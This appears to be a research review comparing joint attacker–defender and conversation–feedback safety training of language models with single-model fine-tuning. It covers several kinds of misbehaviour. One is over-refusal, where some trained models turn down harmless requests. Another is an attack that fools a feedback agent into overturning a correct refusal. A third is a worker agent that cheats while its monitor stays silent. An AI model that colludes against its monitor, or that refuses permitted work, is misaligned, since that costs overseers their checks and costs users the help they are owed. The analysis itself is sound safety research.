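An attacker can sometimes get past both agents by deceiving only the feedback agent. Suppose the conversation agent correctly refuses a harmful request, but text in the request persuades the feedback agent that the refusal was unnecessary. The feedback agent then raises the over-refusing flag and suggests an answer. If the conversation agent follows this advice, the harmful revision goes straight to the user, because the feedback agent checks only the draft.

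Even a rare failure of this kind matters. If each agent fails independently on 10 per cent of attacks, both fail on 1 per cent. If bad advice also turns 1 per cent of the safe drafts into harmful answers, the overall failure rate almost doubles, to 1.9 per cent.

WaltzRL's design gives the feedback agent considerable influence. In the paper's examples, the conversation agent receives the advice as a message in the user's place and is instructed to use helpful suggestions "silently", so the user can't tell which parts of an answer came from the feedback agent. The feedback agent also sometimes dictates a reply, as it did for the question about environmental conservation, which Zhang and colleagues call an emergent behaviour. This is unsurprising because the feedback agent gets the most reward when the revision succeeds, and supplying the words is a direct way to make that happen.

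Training also rewards the feedback agent for overcoming the conversation agent's refusals, a skill that is dangerous when the refusal was right. Zhang and colleagues replaced the feedback agent's advice with a fixed sentence, chosen using the correct labels, that told an untrained conversation agent either to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing. This lowered average ASR from 26.5 to 7.0 per cent, but ORR only from 25.7 to 16.6 per cent. They conclude that detailed advice is especially important for convincing the conversation agent to answer a prompt it has refused.

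One result suggests that bad advice has already caused harm in an untrained pair. On StrongREJECT, the Llama model alone gave no unsafe answers, but the untrained pair had an attack success rate of 3.8 per cent. The feedback agent's advice probably led its partner to abandon some correct refusals, although differences in prompting or chance could have contributed. Joint training reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent. The trained agents therefore mostly avoid the problem on these fixed prompts, but it is unclear whether the conversation agent learned to reject bad advice or the feedback agent stopped giving it.

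The difference matters if an attacker compromises the feedback agent. The conversation agent's reward favours resisting bad advice, but training provides little practice at this if such advice is rare. Stage 2 has 10,000 prompts, and when a prompt leads to a revision, the program selects the revision sample half the time. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent of prompts led to a revision and 1 per cent of the advice was harmful, the conversation agent would receive about 20 harmful suggestions in one pass through the data.

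Experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that agents learn to follow good advice more easily than to resist bad advice. The researchers rewarded agents for moving towards a correct majority and penalised them for moving away from it. Agents then abandoned a right answer despite a correct majority in 2.70 per cent of cases, down from 5.29 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded agents for correcting themselves against a wrong majority and penalised them for giving up a right answer to join it. Agents still gave up right answers this way in 5.63 per cent of cases, the same share as before.

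The paper nevertheless reports a 2.57 per cent improvement in this second test, where the score is the share of good changes minus the share of bad ones. That figure assumes a score of 0.0661 before training, but the published shares give 0.1244 − 0.0563 = 0.0681. The score after training was 0.0678, so unless one of the published shares is a misprint, the extra reward brought no improvement.

Current models differ in how well they judge a partner. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven models on tasks that required deciding how much to rely on an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the best possible strategy, while other models made systematic mistakes. The tests did not involve safety advice, and WaltzRL's conversation agent is a much smaller model.

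Developers could add harmful suggestions to the revision samples so that the conversation agent practises rejecting them. Qu and colleagues similarly train each agent against an adversary that imitates its partner but behaves worse. A separate check of the revised answer would also help, because it would catch a harmful revision whichever agent caused it.

### Cooperation towards harmful ends

Collusion is cooperation between agents against the interests of the people who rely on them. It is a particular danger when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose a worker can either do a task honestly and pass inspection 60 per cent of the time, or cheat and always pass unless a monitor reports it. If both agents earn 1 whenever the work passes, honest work earns each of them 0.6 on average and unreported cheating earns each of them 1, so the monitor loses reward by reporting the worker.

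Through trial and error, RL can lead a worker agent to cheat and its monitor to stay silent, even without a secret agreement between them. If the monitor earns 1 for each correct verdict, whatever happens to the worker, it gains by reporting the cheating. The worker then does better to work honestly.

A simple model from Park and colleagues helps explain why joint training can strengthen cooperation of any kind. Their agents choose between acting independently, which earns R_ind at once, and collaborating, which earns a smaller R_col at first but can lead to a joint reward R_syn. In a two-turn game, they find that an agent should collaborate if

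(R_syn − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col

where π is the probability that its partner collaborates. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, collaboration pays once π reaches 50 per cent. When both agents are learning, each can raise the other's π. Nothing in the condition requires them to earn the joint reward honestly, so it applies equally to a pair that has found a way to deceive its judge.

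WaltzRL's formula for the pair's goal adds both agents' rewards, which shows how a shared reward could go wrong in a safety system. With the stage-2 weights and before the KL penalty, a good draft that goes straight to the user earns 1 for the conversation agent and 0.1 for the feedback agent, a total of 1.1. A bad draft that the feedback agent flags correctly and the conversation agent then repairs earns 0 for the draft, 0.75 for the advice and 1 for the revision, a total of 1.75. A pair actually trained on this total would score higher by writing bad drafts and repairing them than by writing good drafts.

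The actual training avoids this by scoring each agent's samples separately. The agents can still share some incentives, because an error by the judge can raise both their rewards. A strictly zero-sum reward removes all shared incentives. This is an advantage of attacker–defender training over cooperative training, although real systems often add smaller rewards that are not zero-sum.

Making agents less dependent on particular partners could increase this risk, because an agent that cooperates well with any partner may also cooperate well with a malicious one. Park and colleagues warn that their method could cause harm if it enables malicious agents to collaborate with others, but they did not test this. In joint safety training, the risk of collusion is inferred from the rewards and has not been shown in experiments.

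## Joint training compared with safety fine-tuning of a single model

Joint training carries risks that single-model training avoids, such as agents that depend on each other's habits, and it usually requires more resources. It is only worthwhile if it produces a safer model than the same effort spent on one model alone. Most published results don't show whether it does, because they compare a jointly trained model with the same model before that training, and almost any safety training would improve on that.

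### What a fair comparison holds equal

A good control is a model that gets everything the jointly trained one gets except a partner that learns. At least five things should be the same:

- The starting model. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B already resists WildJailbreak's attacks better than Qwen2.5-7B.
- The training prompts. A model that practises only on plain requests will probably do worse on disguised ones for that reason alone.
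- The judge, both in training and in testing. DACE's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak differed by almost 19 points between judges.
- The number of training samples.
- The computation used at inference, when the finished system answers users.

Inference computation matters most for WaltzRL because Zhang and colleagues deploy both agents. Their system cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 39.0 to 4.6 per cent and over-refusal on OR-Bench from 45.3 to 9.9 per cent. But it generated about 2.4 outputs per prompt on OR-Bench, counting drafts, reviews and revisions. A fair single-model control could use the same amount of computation, for example to review and revise its own drafts.

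Developers usually deploy only the defender from attacker–defender training, so running it takes about as much compute as running any other single model. The training prompts matter most in a comparison with safety fine-tuning. In the theory behind AdvGame and MAGIC, the ideal answer to a prompt doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a learning attacker can help only by supplying better practice. How much it helps depends on whether the single-model control practises on plain requests, a fixed collection of disguised ones, or new disguised requests from an attacker that doesn't learn. Only the last control isolates the effect of the attacker's learning.

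### Self-play against a defender that trains alone

Liu and colleagues compare Self-RedTeam, which uses self-play, with a "defender-only" model trained by RL on a fixed set of prompts. Both start from the same model and use the same batch settings. The table shows the versions that were also fine-tuned on the starting model's own answers to preserve chat quality. In each cell, the first figure is for the defender-only model and the second is for Self-RedTeam.

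| Starting model | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) | ASR on HarmBench (%) | ASR on DAN (%) | Compliance on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 94.1 / 93.6 |
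| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 43.2 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 89.4 / 80.6 |

Self-play gives the lower ASR on WildJailbreak for all five models, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On DAN, it helps only the abliterated Llama, the version modified to suppress refusals. On HarmBench, it helps three models by a few points and makes no clear difference to the other two.

Self-play also makes every model refuse more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with these prompts fell by 1.9 points while the attack success rate fell by 13.3, so extra refusals probably explain little of the safety gain. They may explain more of it for the abliterated Llama, whose compliance fell by 8.8 points.

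The smallest differences are probably noise. An appendix gives a second set of results for the self-play version of Llama-3.1-8B, which differ from the first by 2.2 points on WildJailbreak and 2.6 on DAN. Llama's 4.5-point gain on WildJailbreak is only about twice the 2.2-point difference between the two sets.

For Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues report "an additional 17.33% improvement in safety robustness" over the defender-only model. This figure is probably the average of the relative changes on all eleven safety and compliance measures, which comes to almost the same number. One of those changes, a drop from 0.3 to 0.0 per cent on WildGuardTest's plain requests, counts as a 100 per cent improvement. Without it, the average is about 9 per cent.

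#### Differences in the training data

The defender-only model seems to have trained only on plainly worded requests, while in self-play the attacker disguised half of the requests. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only data as static attacks, but the 26,000 prompts they list for RL are all plainly worded, and they used WildJailbreak's disguised prompts for testing. This difference in training prompts would help explain why self-play has its most consistent advantage on WildJailbreak, which tests models on disguised versions of the same kinds of request. A control trained on ready-made disguised prompts could show how much of the gain requires an attacker that learns.

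Self-play also used 50% more training samples. That probably matters less, because the defender-only model soon answered its training prompts almost perfectly, so more prompts of the same kind would have taught it little. Liu and colleagues interpret this success as overfitting to static attacks.

Self-play's lead over defender-only training on WildJailbreak is larger without the extra fine-tuning for every model except the abliterated Llama. For Qwen2.5-14B, the ASR on WildJailbreak is 27.2 per cent with self-play and 51.4 per cent with defender-only training. On DAN, the figures are 4.0 and 12.2 per cent. But the model's AlpacaEval score falls from 36.9 to 21.0 with self-play and to 22.5 with defender-only training, so few developers would want to deploy either version. The fine-tuning moves both models back towards the same starting point, which may be why it narrows the gap.

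Self-play without hidden reasoning avoids this loss, and it still lowered Qwen2.5-14B's attack success rate to 30.8 per cent on WildJailbreak and 8.2 per cent on DAN. Both rates are lower than the full system's, but compliance is also about two points lower. The experiments don't include a defender-only model without hidden reasoning, so it is unclear whether a single model trained this way could do equally well.

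### A learning attacker against a fixed one

Paulus and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the attacker in one version of AdvGame learned only to produce the right output format. It kept rewriting prompts throughout training, so the defenders in both versions practised on newly disguised requests, but it didn't get better at breaking the defender.

Training against the fixed attacker produced 87 per cent of the reduction in Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate achieved with the learning attacker on WildJailbreak, 82 per cent on DAN and 99 per cent on HarmBench. Chat quality was nearly the same, with Arena-Hard scores of 61.8 for the fixed attacker and 61.3 for the learning one. Comparing answers in pairs and averaging the weights each made more difference than letting the attacker learn.

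Paulus and colleagues don't report compliance for the fixed-attacker version, so some of the remaining gain could come from extra refusals.

Training against an attacker that learns might be expected to help most against attacks that adapt to the defender. Liu and colleagues tested their jointly trained defenders against such attacks, as did Paulus and colleagues, and in both studies joint training improved on the starting model. Neither group reports the same tests for its control, so it is unclear whether single-model training would have done as well.

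### What the second agent costs

Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for defender-only training. Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer across two models and attribute this to the additional samples. With the extra fine-tuning, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, but self-play took 15 per cent longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

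AdvGame uses more compute than safety fine-tuning of a single model because it trains two separate models. Each run could use up to 768 GPU-hours, half to generate text and half to train. Keeping the attacker fixed would avoid most of its updates, but it would still have to write prompts.

A second agent can also fail in ways that a single model can't. In self-play with Llama, Liu and colleagues saw the attacker refuse to write attacks in fewer than 10 per cent of checkpoints. The refusals appeared by step 200 in one run, while another run with the same random seed for its prompts had none. A developer therefore has to monitor the attacker as well as the defender.

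Joint training also produces an attacker that developers can use for testing. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker got harmful answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on 55.6 per cent of HarmBench's requests, a higher rate than the adaptive attacks PAIR and TAP achieved. Having this attacker offsets some of the cost of joint training for a developer who would otherwise have to build a red-teaming tool. Outsiders could also misuse it, and Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping such attackers in controlled settings.

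### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Safety fine-tuning of a single model can use methods other than RL on a fixed set of prompts. Latent adversarial training changes a model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers and trains it to answer safely anyway, so no second model has to write attacks. Circuit breakers train the model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful text, so that it can't complete a harmful answer even if it starts one.

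Liu and colleagues compared both methods with Self-RedTeam, using the version with extra fine-tuning.

| Model and method | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) | ASR on HarmBench (%) | ASR on DAN (%) | Compliance on XSTest (%) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 67.5 | 25.9 | 54.0 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.2 | 13.8 | 21.3 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
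| Circuit breakers | 31.2 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 86.4 | 27.8 | 39.0 | 94.8 | 35.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 48.4 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 96.4 | 35.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 22.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 32.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 86.5 | 28.9 | 36.3 | 95.2 | 35.5 |

Latent adversarial training has the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, but the Llama model trained this way answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless requests. The same model answered 82.4 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. It seems to have learned to refuse short requests that contain alarming words, so a developer who measured over-refusal only on WildJailbreak would have missed most of this over-refusal.

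Circuit breakers had almost no effect on Qwen, but on Llama they beat Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, DAN and AlpacaEval, with similar compliance on XSTest. Of the three attack sets in the table, Self-RedTeam did better only on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers give only limited safety gains, which fits the Qwen results but not the Llama results. For Llama, circuit breakers are a serious alternative to joint training and don't require a second agent.

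The failure of circuit breakers on Qwen may come from their settings, and better settings might improve the result. Liu and colleagues point out that both single-model methods are sensitive to details such as which layers they change, whereas Self-RedTeam's settings worked on both models without adjustment. This is a practical advantage for joint training.

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with three released models, one for each of the same two methods and one for LifelongSA. AdvGame preserved general ability better than these models and had competitive safety scores, but it did worse than all three on DAN. LifelongSA had the lowest ASR but lost the most general ability. The released models start from Llama-3-8B and AdvGame from Llama-3.1-8B, which Paulus and colleagues consider similar enough to compare.

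Joint training can also reduce harm by making a model refuse too much. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with a version of AdvGame that learns from scores instead of comparisons, the attack success rate fell to 1.5 per cent on WildJailbreak and 0.3 per cent on DAN, but the model answered only 45.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

### Safety training in a large released model

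Developers of large models combine several kinds of single-model training, some of which also adapt to the model's weaknesses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this in detail for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. The company first trained two specialised models, one for reasoning and tool use and one for safety and alignment, then used both as teachers for the final model. This involves several models but isn't joint training, because the safety teacher finished its own training before it taught Beam.

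The safety teacher began with supervised fine-tuning based on deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the written safety policy and produces several answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A judge discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it weighs safety principles in general instead of reciting the policy.
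4. The safety teacher trains on the results without seeing the policy, so it has to learn to reason about safety itself.

Reflection AI built the prompts for this stage in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the next round's data. Alternating between training and searching adapts more slowly than joint training, but it still updates the data to cover the weaknesses found in each round.

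Reflection AI then ran RL on a mixture of single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools, leaving out tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably. This focuses training on prompts that the model still gets wrong, as a learning attacker does. But the selection is based on the model's abilities before RL, so it can't adapt as the model changes during RL.

For a jailbreak, the judge also receives the plain request that the prompt disguises. A response to a harmful request passes if it refuses or "pivots" by helping with a different, safe goal. OpenAI's 2025 safe-completion training also moves away from refusal as the goal and focuses on whether the answer's content is safe and useful. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, rewards a safe answer to a harmful prompt less than a refusal.

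Beam's safety teacher still showed the familiar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. During RL, its rate of refusing or pivoting on harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5 per cent. The training mixture may have contributed to this, because it contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would pass five tasks out of six. Combining the two teachers then reversed much of the change, lowering the refusal-or-pivot rate on harmful requests by 4.4 per cent and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 per cent. Over both stages, this rate rose by about 3.5 per cent and compliance with harmless requests fell by about 1.6 per cent.

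In an early test, increasing the safety teacher from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data reduced over-refusal by 48.7 per cent, although the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1 per cent. The self-play and fixed-attacker experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much a learning attacker would help a model of Beam's size.

In Reflection AI's own tests, about half of which use adversarial conversations, Beam refuses or pivots on 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests it turns down seem to involve sensitive subjects. On 100,000 ordinary prompts from real users, it refused 2.3 per cent and pivoted on another 1.1 per cent, rates similar to those of other open-weight models. Reflection AI did not train a version of Beam against a learning attacker for comparison.

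OpenAI combined the two approaches by training GPT-5.6 on attacks from the jointly trained GPT-Red, so the released model could benefit from joint training without being jointly trained itself.

### When a single model is the better choice

The next table lists the closest controls, including two for agents that use tools. It gives ASR for the untrained model, the control and the jointly trained model, and the share of the total reduction in ASR that the control achieved.

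| System, model and test | Control | ASR: untrained / control / joint (%) | Control's share of the reduction (%) | Extra cost of joint training | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | Defender alone, fixed prompts | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 64 | 50% more samples; 15% more time on Qwen2.5-7B | Control seems to practise only on plain requests |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | Defender alone, fixed prompts | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 90 | 50% more samples; no more time | Same as above |
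| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | Fixed attacker | 69.6 / 16.6 / 8.5 | 87 | Updates to a second model | Control's compliance unknown |
| AgentSafeEvo, Qwen3-8B, Agent-SafetyBench | Fixed attacker | 49.1 / 31.0 / 17.8 | 58 | Updates to a second model | Task weighting accounts for 5 of the 13 points gained |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B, adaptive injections | Defender alone, fixed attacks | 41.3 / 31.0 / 25.8 | 66 | Training a second model | Joint defender also met attacks that adapt during a task |

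In these comparisons, training without a learning opponent achieved 58 to 90 per cent of the reduction in ASR that joint training achieved. A developer who has done no safety training can therefore get most of the benefit by training a single model, and may gain more by improving the judge or the training method before adding a second agent.

Training a single model is also enough if the main concern is plainly worded harmful requests. On HarmBench's plain requests, defender-only training reduced Qwen2.5-14B's ASR from 5.6 per cent to 1.1, and self-play reduced it to 1.0. The two methods also differed by less than one point for each of the other models.

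Joint training makes more sense when attackers keep inventing new disguises and the developer has no good collection of them. It may also make more sense for a model with few existing safeguards, since the abliterated Llama gained the most from self-play on WildJailbreak. Even then, the developer may not need to train the released model jointly. CoER's attackers were useful even for a model that had never trained with them, so a developer could train an attacker jointly with a defender smaller than the released model, then use the attacker's output to train the released model alone.
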